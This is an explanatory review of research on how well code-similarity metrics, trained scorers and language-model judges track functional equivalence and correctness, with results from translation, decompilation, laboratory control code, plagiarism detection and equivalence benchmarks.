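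Ghoummaid and colleagues repeated the test and got much lower correlations for BLEU, with three coefficients ranging from 0.15 to 0.29, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for Zhou and colleagues. CodeBERTScore's correlations were similar in both papers. Differences in tokenizing and smoothing could explain the gap, since they have a large effect on BLEU when a snippet is only one line long. Both papers give the number of model-written snippets as 2,860, but that total includes the references.

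### Why ratings are weaker evidence than running the code

Most of these scales measure usefulness. On Evtikhiev and colleagues' scale, a snippet that needs a slight change gets a 3. A careful grader would therefore give the mutant of f with `total -= i` a 3, one step below a perfect program, although the mutant is wrong for every n above 1. A metric that gives the mutant a high score agrees well with that grader.

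Evtikhiev and colleagues use an example to defend giving credit to failing code. The task is to remove `None` values from a dictionary. One answer, `print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))`, has an extra closing bracket, and its condition also removes zeros and empty strings. Another answer only lists the values. Neither is equivalent to a correct solution, but the first is more helpful because a developer could repair it in seconds.

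Ratings in newer studies also cover more than function. For *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), two evaluators scored each of 150 translated programs and 150 generated functions. They rated the code's intrinsic quality, such as readability, and how well it followed the instruction, then gave an overall score from 1 to 5. The Pearson correlation between the overall scores and chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts tokens, was 0.34 for translation and 0.65 for generation. The two evaluators correlated with each other at 0.86 and 0.80, respectively. *DevBench* (2026) used three annotators' scores for 450 code completions to validate an automatic judge of relevance and helpfulness, which also differ from equivalence.

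Programmers asked directly whether two programs are equivalent can still be wrong, because people who read code can miss faults that a test would reveal. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) asked 49 professional programmers to compare model-written solutions to HumanEval problems with the reference solutions. For each pair, the programmers first judged whether the two programs were functionally equivalent, without knowing which one a model had written, and then rated how useful the model's program was and how much effort it would take to correct. The analysis covers 46 participants and 290 programs by five models.

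The table gives Pearson correlations. A higher effort rating means less work.

| Measure | Passing the tests | Judged equivalence | Judged usefulness | Judged ease of fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests | – | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Edit similarity | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Both similarity metrics agree more closely with people's judgements of equivalence than with the test results, possibly because people also treat resemblance to the reference as a sign that a program is correct. A metric and a rater can then agree and both be wrong, because both rely on that resemblance.

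The sample exaggerates this difference. Dibia and colleagues deliberately included many programs that passed the tests but looked unlike the reference, or failed but looked similar to it, which lowers the correlation between similarity and test results. In an ordinary sample of the strongest model's programs, the two measures agreed about 70% of the time.

### Failing code that is quick to fix

The best argument for similarity metrics is that programmers often want code they can easily correct. In Dibia and colleagues' study, usefulness had a correlation of 0.94 with ease of fixing and 0.87 with judged equivalence. Participants rated 90 of the 213 failing programs (42%) at least "somewhat useful", along with 75 of the 77 passing ones. One failing program, which counts even and odd numbers, has an edit similarity of 0.93 to the reference and fails its tests only because it does not take an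 absolute value.

The 42% is probably too high for ordinary use, because the sample contains so many failing programs that resemble the reference. Even so, a test result treats all failures alike, and similarity helps to tell them apart. Failing programs with low edit similarity mostly got low ratings for usefulness, while those with high similarity got mixed ones. Dibia and colleagues therefore propose a combined score,

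combined = min(1, pass + edit similarity),

where pass is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. Every passing program scores 1, and a failing program keeps its edit similarity. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with usefulness, compared with 0.61 for test results alone and 0.48 for edit similarity alone.

Editing effort depends on how much of a program has to change, whereas equivalence depends on whether any input gives a different output. Replacing `+=` with `-=` in f leaves an edit similarity of about 0.98. This score reflects the editing effort correctly, since one keystroke would repair the program, but it is misleading as a measure of equivalence because the two versions give different outputs for some inputs.

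However, edit similarity is only a rough measure of effort, and test results predicted the effort ratings better. Edit similarity counts the edits needed to reach one reference, but a programmer only needs to reach the nearest correct program. The closed form of f needs no edits when n is 0 or more, yet its edit similarity to the loop is low. Dibia and colleagues suggest that such cases are fairly rare, because programmers prefer conventional solutions and models learn them.

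Counting edits also leaves out the time needed to find the fault. Participants could see the correct solution next to the model's program, which a programmer at work usually cannot, and they estimated the effort without making the repair. A wrong operator is easy to replace, but finding it may take much longer than rewriting a line that is obviously wrong.

*David vs. Goliath*, a more recent study, found a similar advantage for edit similarity where outputs are hard to compare. Eleven experts rated programs that five models wrote in Scenic, a language for describing driving scenes. Edit similarity correlated most strongly with their ratings, and significantly more strongly than BLEU. Scenic programs can place cars at random, so two runs of the same program may produce different scenes, and comparing one run each of two programs would not show whether they are equivalent. For a preliminary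 evaluation, the study recommends combining edit similarity with the share of programs that compile.

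## Results from translation, decompilation, plagiarism detection and laboratory control

Researchers mostly use similarity metrics to score the output of practical tools. Dristi and Dwyer searched for papers that used CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU, CodeBERTScore or CodeScore, and found that CodeBLEU was the most common, with 93 papers. Their count leaves out papers that only mention a metric, but it does not separate papers that relied on CodeBLEU alone from those that also ran tests.

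Some recent work uses both execution and similarity metrics. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) counts a translation as successful only if it passes every test, and adds CodeBLEU as a complement that does not guarantee equivalence. *Decompile-Bench* (2025) runs the recovered code to assess function and uses edit similarity to assess readability. A survey, *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), still lists BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR as common measures, but calls similarity a convenient proxy that need not imply correctness.

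Studies that report both kinds of result show how the metrics behave on practical tasks, where a wrong program can waste time or damage equipment. These studies are less controlled than the tests on edited programs, which change one thing at a time. Two translation tools can differ in training data, languages and coding style at once, so an applied study can rarely show why one scored higher.

### Translation between programming languages

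*An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 techniques across five languages. Nearly all of them had an average CodeBLEU score above 70 out of 100, but their test results varied widely. On G-TransEval, a set of 400 problems with tests, UniTrans passed 94%, VIM-PT 34% and StructCoder 19%. UniTrans has a large language model translate the code, then tests and repairs the result. The other two are much smaller networks trained to translate code. All three had similar CodeBLEU scores, so the metric hardly distinguishes tools whose translations usually work from tools whose translations usually fail.

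The choice of languages may explain part of this near-tie. StructCoder translates only between Java and C#, which share much of their syntax, whereas UniTrans's average covers ten pairs of languages. The difference in correctness remains on the same pair, since UniTrans passed 98% of the translations between Java and C#.

CodeBLEU is more informative about the outputs of a single technique. Passing translations scored 16 to 28 points higher on average than failing ones for the smaller trained networks, but only 10 to 13 points higher for the techniques that worked best, the large language models and the methods built on them. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to large models translating what a program does instead of going line by line, so their correct output can look unlike the reference. The gap would also shrink if the large models' failed translations looked more like the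 reference, and the averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Fan and colleagues also inspected failed translations by hand. Static semantic errors, most often a function signature that did not meet the requirements, made up almost half of the failures on single functions and 71% of those on whole classes. A wrong type in a signature changes very little text, but it can stop the whole program from compiling.

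### Recovering source code from compiled programs

A decompiler turns machine code back into a higher-level language. Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, tested three tools that translate machine code into the intermediate language of the LLVM compiler framework. One was LLM Compiler, a language model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, and the other two, RetDec and McToll, follow hand-written rules. The test had four steps:

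1. Csmith, a generator made for testing compilers, wrote 1,024 random C programs. Each program computes a checksum from its intermediate values.
2. A compiler built each program twice, once without optimisation (O0) and once with heavy optimisation (O3).
3. Each tool translated the compiled program, and a compiler built the result.
4. The researchers ran the new program and compared its checksum with the original's.

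Csmith's programs read no input, so a single run tests each one completely. The labels are therefore more reliable than those from a short test suite, although there is a small chance that different results share a checksum.

McToll failed to translate any of the programs, and none of RetDec's output gave the right checksum. The comparison with similarity scores therefore depends entirely on LLM Compiler.

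| Outcome for LLM Compiler | O0 | O3 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 458 | 105 |
| Crashed or ran too long | 26 | 12 |
| Wrong checksum | 202 | 264 |
| Right checksum | 338 (33%) | 643 (63%) |

The published table swaps the O0 and O3 counts of compilation errors and wrong checksums relative to the figures above, but the columns add up to 1,024 only when the counts are arranged as they are here.

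Näumann and colleagues then compared the original assembly code (machine code in readable form) with that of the rebuilt program. They could do this only for output that compiled.

| Level and metric | Mean, right checksum | Mean, all other programs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| O0, BLEU | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| O0, CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| O3, BLEU | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| O3, CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

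The O0 results support the paper's conclusion that BLEU scores are unrelated to equivalence, but CodeBLEU's correlation of 0.35 at O3 is too large to dismiss. If the scores of correct and incorrect programs followed normal curves of equal width, that correlation would mean that a correct program outscores an incorrect one about 72% of the time, much as in the HumanEval studies.

The metrics are more misleading when used to compare the two optimisation levels. Both average higher at O0, even though the model succeeded about half as often there, possibly because unoptimised code repeatedly moves values to and from memory in the same few ways, so any two programs share many n-grams.

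Many individual programs with BLEU scores above 0.9 failed the checksum test, while many with scores below 0.7 passed. One of the paper's examples involves `lea`, an instruction that calculates a memory address. A decompiler may misread it as an instruction to fetch the value stored at that address, which changes the result but leaves most of the text intact. Conversely, the compiler may optimise a correct translation into quite different instructions, which lowers its BLEU score.

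Random programs are unlike the code people write, and the model may have seen few of them in training. Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries*, instead used short functions adapted from HumanEval. They trained a decompiler for Dart, a language for building apps, three times from different random starting points, and each version generated ten candidates for each of 141 tasks. Spearman's ρ between a task's best CodeBLEU score and whether at least one candidate passed the tests was between 0.22 and 0.25. Compiling was also weak evidence of correctness, since only 21% to 23% of the candidates that compiled passed their tests.

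In an earlier part of the study, CodeBLEU scores gave little sign that extra training on Dart programs had badly damaged one model, Qwen3-8B. The training reduced the model's pass rate from 6.4% to 0.7%, while its CodeBLEU score fell only from 0.767 to 0.746, a change too small to distinguish from chance. This comparison is less direct than the one on 141 tasks because the two measures used different sets of functions, 154 for the tests and 73 for CodeBLEU.

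### Control code for X-ray experiments

A synchrotron produces intense X-rays, which scientists use at experimental stations called beamlines. Time on a beamline is scarce, and faulty control code can damage the equipment. For *EnvTrace* (2025), van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues built a simulator of a beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The simulator runs the same Python control code as the real beamline.

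They ran the reference and the candidate in the simulator and recorded every change to a device's state, with its value and time. The behaviour score compares the two records. For tasks without temperature control it is

score = 0.8 × (share of matching changes) + 0.2 × (timing score).

For tasks that involve heating, the weight given to matching changes falls to 0.6, and a temperature score gets a weight of 0.2. The study tested 31 model set-ups on 116 simple commands and 20 longer tasks with loops or conditions. It used CodeBLEU only on the longer tasks, because single commands have too little structure to compare. Two beamline scientists also wrote code for the longer tasks and corrected it in the simulator.

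| Author of the code | Behaviour score | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist 1 | 93.5 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| Scientist 2 | 84.6 | 48.6 |
| Athene-v2 | 58.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32.8B) | 42.7 | 57.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.0 | 40.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Athene-v2 have the same CodeBLEU score, but their behaviour scores differ by 30 points. Scientist 1 has the best behaviour score on the longer tasks but a lower CodeBLEU score than Qwen2.5-Coder, whose programs mostly failed. The reference programs may contribute to this, because two scientists wrote them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would give models with a similar coding style an advantage over people.

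Across the 31 set-ups in the study by Van der Vleuten and colleagues, Spearman's ρ between the behaviour score and CodeBLEU is 0.77, calculated from the full table. It falls to 0.48 among the 18 set-ups with behaviour scores of 80 or more. CodeBLEU is therefore useful for identifying very weak models but less useful for choosing among good ones. The study describes a lack of correlation between behaviour and text-based scores, which is too strong for comparisons between models.

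CodeBLEU also has a high floor in this study. Phi-3.5's output scored 40 despite having the maximum possible edit distance from the references. The study used a version of CodeBLEU that gives extra weight to the tree and data-flow parts, probably the recommended version, which weights each at 0.4. A score of exactly 40 suggests that one of these parts defaulted to its maximum value. All 31 set-ups scored between 38 and 61, so a score of 57 is near the top of the observed range.

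In one task, the user asked for a scan over a grid of positions. GPT-4o used a different scanning function than the reference did and added comments. This answer scores 0 on exact text matching, but all 94 recorded changes matched and the behaviour score was 97%.

Athene-v2 made the opposite kind of error on another grid scan, which was to cover 0.3 mm by 0.6 mm. Its code copied the reference except for two function names:

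| Reference | Athene-v2 |
|---|---|
| `sam.xabs(x)` | `sam.xr(x)` |
| `sam.yabs(y)` | `sam.yr(y)` |

The reference code moves the sample *to* each position, while Athene-v2's code moves it *by* that distance, so the moves add up. Starting from zero, the sample ends at 1.8 mm and 3.6 mm, six times as far as intended in each direction. If each name, number and symbol counts as one token, 52 of the 54 tokens match and BLEU is 0.90.

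The behaviour score has a similar weakness, because it measures how alike two records are. GPT-5 solved the same task with a zigzag path that visits the same points in a different order. Van der Vleuten and colleagues consider this correct, but it scored only 65%, while Athene-v2's faulty code scored 53%. The zigzag version also moves by relative distances, so it scans the right area only if the sample starts at zero. The reference has no such condition, so the two programs are equivalent only for that starting position.

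### Plagiarism detection

Teachers and contest organisers use similarity scores to find copied programs. In *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, Ebrahim and Joy (2026) compared five metrics with two dedicated detectors, JPlag and Dolos. JPlag searches for long matching runs of tokens, and Dolos compares fingerprints of the programs' syntax trees.

The programs came from two Java datasets. ConPlag has 251 plagiarised and 660 independent pairs from programming contests. It comes in two versions, with and without the standard code that contestants paste into every solution. IRPlag has 365 plagiarised and 95 independent pairs from introductory programming tasks.

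Both datasets sort the copies into six levels of disguise:

- **Level 1:** changed comments or layout
- **Level 2:** new names
- **Level 3:** added, removed or reordered declarations
- **Level 4:** functions split, merged or given different parameters
- **Level 5:** equivalent control structures, such as a `while` loop for a `for` loop
- **Level 6:** rewritten expressions and conditions

Ebrahim and Joy measured the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC), the probability that a random plagiarised pair scores higher than a random independent pair. Guessing gives 0.5. On unprocessed code from all the datasets combined, Dolos reached 0.864, CrystalBLEU 0.850, CodeBLEU 0.837, RUBY 0.822 and JPlag 0.777. TSED and CodeBERTScore scored lower than JPlag.

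The two detectors clean up the code before comparing it. When Ebrahim and Joy removed comments, extra spaces and import lines for the metrics too, CrystalBLEU rose to 0.879 and overtook Dolos by only 0.015. The combined data count every ConPlag pair twice, once in each version. The reported margins of error are probably too narrow because they treat the two versions as separate pairs.

The next table gives the AUROC for each level of disguise after this clean-up.

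| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrystalBLEU | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| CodeBLEU | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Dolos | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| JPlag | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Most methods almost always find copies with changed names or layout, but all of them do worse once the copier reorganises functions or rewrites the logic. CodeBERTScore gave nearly every pair a score above 0.99. Its network accepts at most 512 tokens, while the original ConPlag programs average 1,085, so much of the code was often left out. Ebrahim and Joy recommend using the better metrics to find suspicious pairs, then having a dedicated detector and a person check the results.

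These results are useful to teachers but provide little evidence about equivalence, because the programs in the independent pairs also do the same job. Slobodkin and Sadovnikov (2023), in *Towards a Dataset of Programming Contest Plagiarism in Java*, built ConPlag entirely from accepted solutions and paired only solutions to the same problem. If the contest's tests were sound, all 911 pairs are equivalent on valid inputs, apart from those for problems that allow several correct answers. A perfect equivalence metric would give every pair the same high score, so its AUROC for detecting plagiarism would be 0.5. CrystalBLEU does well on this task partly because it gives low scores to equivalent programs that were written independently.

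A plagiarism detector looks for shared origin, and a copied program can behave differently from its source. If a student copies the summing function f and changes `+=` to `-=`, the result is still a copy, and a good detector should score it high. If another student works out the closed form independently, the detector should score that program low. An equivalence metric has to rank the two programs in the opposite order.

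## Metrics trained on execution results and language models as judges

Similarity metrics don't run code, and they weren't designed to predict its behaviour. Either fact could explain why they give broken near-copies such high scores. If behaviour can't be determined by reading code, no metric that only reads code will do much better. If the problem is the metrics' design, a method that reads the same text but is designed to predict behaviour should improve on them. Researchers have tried training a network on test results and asking a language model to judge behaviour directly.

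### How CodeScore learns from test results

CodeScore predicts the share of tests that a candidate program would pass. Its 267,162 training examples come from running about 42 model-written solutions to each APPS problem on an average of 181 tests per problem. Each example is labelled with the solution's pass rate.

The network, a small model of code called UniXcoder, reads the candidate, the reference and the task description as one text. A second network turns the vector of the first token into a predicted pass rate and a probability that the program runs without an error. Training reduces

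loss = (predicted pass rate − actual pass rate)² − log(probability given to the correct answer on whether it runs).

BERTScore averages over tokens, so one wrong operator barely changes the score. CodeScore doesn't end with such an average, and training can in principle make its output depend on a single token.

CodeScore also works when either the reference or the task description is missing. The table gives Spearman's ρ with the pass rate on all the tests. The researchers trained CodeScore further on MBPP-Eval's training data before testing it there, but used no training data from HE-Eval.

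| Score | APPS-Eval | MBPP-Eval | HE-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| COMET | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| CodeScore, reference only | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| CodeScore, description only | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| CodeScore, both | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Running the benchmark's original tests | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

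The gain comes mainly from the training rather than a better network. When the researchers replaced UniXcoder with CodeBERT, the network from which CodeBERTScore's encoders derive, ρ on HE-Eval was still 0.62, about twice CodeBERTScore's 0.32. However, the version with CodeBERT also took the task description as input.

CodeScore is almost as accurate without a reference program as with one, so most of its accuracy can't come from comparing two programs. It may instead detect hard tasks, or candidates that look unfinished. Scoring candidates without a reference or a description would help separate these explanations.

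Its absolute error is less impressive than its correlation. On APPS-Eval, its lowest mean error was 0.104, but giving every program a 0 would produce an error of 0.179, the average pass rate. The paper's reported error of 0.116 for BLEU must be a mistake, because BLEU's mean score is 0.009 and its error therefore can't be less than 0.170.

On this data, CodeScore takes about 44 times as long as BLEU, and running all 181 tests takes about 20,700 times as long as BLEU. The few tests that come with MBPP and HumanEval still predict the full pass rate better than CodeScore does.

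### Why CodeScore fails on near-copies

The CodeScore paper opens with a bubble sort in which `=` has replaced `>` in a comparison. The program doesn't compile, yet its BLEU score is 0.96, while a correct rewrite scores 0.20. CodeScore's designers therefore knew that near-copies of correct code can fail, but their test data contains hardly any such programs.

The published CodeScore model's mean error rose from 0.08 on its own test data to 0.75 on LoCaL, the set of mutants and optimised programs that Dristi and Dwyer built. Unfamiliar programming problems are unlikely to be the main cause, because CodeScore's errors were largest on the LoCaL pairs from APPS, the benchmark its training data came from.

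Maveli and colleagues found the same weakness on SeqCoBench, their set of edited Python programs. CodeScore's average precision was 46.5, lower than that of every other similarity metric and close to the 47.0 that would result from ranking every small harmful edit first. Their figures imply that copies with `*` changed to `/` had a mean CodeScore of at least 0.94.

A likely explanation is that resemblance to the reference was a good sign of correctness in the training data. A network that learned to rely on this resemblance would predict pass rates well on similar data but fail on mutants. Training on execution results doesn't help with kinds of errors that are missing from the training examples.

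### Retraining CodeScore on LoCaL

To add the missing kind of example, Dristi and Dwyer then trained new versions of CodeScore on 2,026 pairs, replacing between 0% and 100% of the original pairs with pairs from LoCaL. All the labels came from differential fuzzing. They trained five models for each mixture and tested them on 259 of the original pairs and 259 LoCaL pairs from PIE, which they had kept out of training.

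| Share of LoCaL pairs in training | Error on held-out LoCaL pairs | Error on original data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.07 | 0.48 |

Training on about 200 LoCaL pairs halved the error on the held-out ones. Dristi and Dwyer also stress that performance on the original data stayed roughly the same, but it was already poor. The published CodeScore, trained on over a hundred times as much data, had an error of 0.08 on such pairs. The average pass rates on APPS-Eval and MBPP-Eval are 0.18 and 0.29, so giving every pair a 0 would probably have beaten all the retrained models on this data.

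The improvement on LoCaL doesn't show that the network learned what programs do, because the programs' looks alone nearly give away the answer there. Consider a rule that gives near-identical pairs a 0 and all other pairs a 1. If it separated the mutants from the optimised programs perfectly, its error on the whole of LoCaL would be

(2,652 × 0.093 + 465 × 0.015) / 3,117 = 0.08,

where 2,652 and 465 are the numbers of mutants and optimised programs, 0.093 is the mutants' average functional similarity and 0.015 is the optimised programs' average distance from 1. That is about as good as the best retrained model, and the rule never considers what either program computes. Holding out PIE doesn't exclude this shortcut, because the same tool made the mutants for PIE and for the training problems.

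The results on the original data suggest that the network didn't follow the rule strictly. Most of those pairs look different and behave differently, so the rule would give them a 1, and its error would be larger than 0.48. The network may have learned a weaker form of the rule, or it may have also learned something about function.

Testing the network on near-identical pairs that are equivalent would help to settle whether it learned the shortcut. If it had, it would give a low score to a copy of the summing function f with one variable renamed. Dristi and Dwyer, who call their experiment exploratory, did not include this test.

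*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* comes closer to such a test. Its benchmark, CETBench, applies one to five edits to pairs of contest solutions and uses the problems' tests to check whether each edit is harmless. The researchers fine-tuned language models on a mixture of edited and unedited pairs, and the table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder 7B answered correctly before and after fine-tuning.

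| Pair | Equivalent? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one program, harmless edits | Yes | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| Copies of one program, at least one harmful edit | No | 30.5% | 82.7% |
| Correct and wrong submissions, unedited | No | 43% | 46% |
| Correct and wrong submissions, harmless edits | No | 47.6% | 39.4% |

After fine-tuning, the model could tell harmful edits from harmless ones, which the shortcut could not do. But it still missed more than half of the unedited wrong submissions, so it was much better at spotting the benchmark's edits than programmers' mistakes. Mistral 7B improved at both, and its accuracy on unedited wrong submissions rose from about 25% to 60%.

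### Comparing code with the task description

MATCH and CODE-DITING compare the candidate with the task description rather than with a reference program, so they estimate correctness, not equivalence. If the description allows only one output for each valid input, any two correct programs are also equivalent on those inputs.

For MATCH, Ghoummaid and colleagues used *contrastive learning*, which moves the vectors of matching items together and those of mismatched items apart. One encoder handles the description and another the code. A further layer maps both into a shared space, where the score s is their cosine similarity. For each example, training reduces

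loss = 1 − s if the program passes its tests, and max(0, s − m) if it fails.

The margin m sets how low a failing program's score must be before the loss reaches zero. For the task "sum the numbers below n", training on both versions would move f closer to the description and the mutant with `-=` further from it, although the two programs' texts are nearly identical.

On HumanEval, the better version of MATCH reached a Kendall's τ of 0.67 in Python, compared with 0.46 for CodeBERTScore. Its τ was 0.49 in C++ and 0.44 in JavaScript, slightly below ICE-Score, which uses a language model to grade the code. On MBPP-Eval, MATCH reached 0.37, ahead of CodeScore without a reference (0.34) and ROUGE-1 (0.27).

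The HumanEval comparison favours MATCH because it was trained on labelled programs from the same benchmark, while most of the other metrics were not. Ghoummaid and colleagues split the data at random. If they split it by program rather than by problem, the training data included labelled answers to the test problems. They say that MATCH tends to give high scores to code with minor typos, which they consider useful for developers. A minor typo can still change every output, so they recommend adding unit tests for edge cases.

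The models in *CODE-DITING* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) generate reasoning before a verdict on whether a program meets its description. To create training data, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, to generate explanations with verdicts. They discarded explanations whose verdict contradicted the tests and used another model to remove incoherent ones. They then trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the remaining 17,000 examples, half of which contained correct programs.

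The trained model judges each program seven times, and the majority verdict is final. If each verdict were independent and right 70% of the time, the majority would be right 87% of the time. But the verdicts all come from the same model judging the same program, so the same error can occur in all seven, and voting can't correct it.

The table gives the accuracy on three sets of model-written programs. The last row shows the result of always giving the more common answer.

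| Judge | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 92.5% | 82.8% | 74.8% |
| CODE-DITING 7B | 88.3% | 80.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 80.7% | 70.6% |
| CODE-DITING 1.5B | 84.2% | 77.8% | 68.1% |
| Always the same answer | 75.0% | 65.9% | 59.9% |

CODE-DITING 7B scores 13 to 15 percentage points above the last row on each set. All the judges do worst on BigCodeBench, whose tasks draw on 139 software libraries. Judging these tasks requires knowing what the library functions do as well as following the program's logic.

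### Asking language models about equivalence

A language model can also judge whether two programs are equivalent. Maveli and colleagues scored each pair of programs by dividing the model's probability of answering "YES" by the combined probability of "YES" and "NO". On SeqCoBench, six of the eight open models they tested had lower average precision than BLEU (48.5), and three scored below the 42.1 expected from a random order. They concluded that these models had a weak understanding of what code does.

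Their additional results suggest the prompt was part of the problem. Adding one equivalent and one non-equivalent example raised StarCoder2 15B from 50.8 to 97.8 and CodeLlama 34B from 46.6 to 92.5. The examples may have made the task clearer, but they also showed what the benchmark's edits looked like. Without examples, GPT-4o mini scored 83.7 and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B 85.2. A method that recognised unrelated programs but guessed on small edits would score about 69, so both models must have distinguished many harmful edits from harmless ones.

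None of these models ran the code either, so their results suggest that a lack of execution alone does not explain why the older metrics failed.

Small edits to short functions are now a fairly easy test, and newer benchmarks use harder pairs. In early 2025, Li and colleagues tested 17 models on EquiBench, where half of the program pairs are equivalent. The best model, o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time. It reached 88.2% on contest solutions with renamed variables and 84.2% on solutions with different algorithms, but only 59.0% on programs for graphics processors. It recognized only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs in that last group, because a compiler had restructured the loops and memory use so heavily that the programs looked unrelated.

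The model could also miss a small harmful change. It correctly judged one pair of graphics programs equivalent, but it gave the same answer after Li and colleagues deleted a line that makes parallel threads wait for each other. When the researchers hinted that such lines were missing, the model found the error and explained it correctly.

CETBench has results for later models, including GPT-5.1 from November 2025. All the programs solve easy contest problems in Python. The table shows the share of correct answers.

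| Pair | Equivalent? | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one program, harmless edits | Yes | 97.0% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Copies of one program, at least one harmful edit | No | 81.0% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| Two correct solutions, unedited | Yes | 73% | 71% | 54% |
| Correct and wrong submissions, unedited | No | 67% | 87% | 85% |
| Solutions to different problems, unedited | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |

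Similarity metrics do worst on edited copies, but GPT-5.1 recognises more than 90% of both harmless and harmful edits to them. It also rejects 85% of real wrong submissions. However, it accepts as equivalent only about half of the pairs in which two people solved the same problem correctly in different ways.

Some of these apparent mistakes may be correct answers to the question the model received. CETBench's prompts omit the problem description, so the model isn't told which inputs are valid. A model shown f and its closed form without a stated domain could correctly call them non-equivalent, because they differ at −1. A stronger model may find more such inputs, which could explain why GPT-5.1 does worse than GPT-5-nano here. EquiBench includes the description for contest problems, and o3-mini did much better there on pairs that use different algorithms.

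Accuracy on non-equivalent pairs also overstates a model's ability to judge equivalence if the model tends to answer "no". The CETBench researchers read the models' explanations for pairs of different solutions with a harmful edit. In many correct verdicts, the model attributed non-equivalence to the difference in algorithm and overlooked the edit that had broken the program. Writing out the reasoning did not always help, and it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on copies with harmful edits from 81.0% to 65.5%.

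Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.1, so these figures probably understate what the best models can do now. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) examined cases that models still got wrong. In 11 of them, the model labelled the programs equivalent because they looked alike or used the same algorithm, without comparing their behaviour. In six others, it compared their behaviour but misread the property that decided the answer. Some other cases were not reasoning errors, because running the programs contradicted the label or the problem allowed several valid outputs.

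The researchers then gave the failed cases to two more models. Claude Opus alone solved 17 of them and Gemini alone solved 12, so different models make partly different mistakes. Asking a second model may therefore catch errors that repeated votes by one model would miss.

A verdict is easier to trust when it comes with checkable evidence. Wang and colleagues distinguish between evidence about what one program does when run from a given starting state and evidence that relates the behaviour of two programs across many states. One input on which the outputs differ is enough to support a verdict of "not equivalent", but a verdict of "equivalent" needs a proof.
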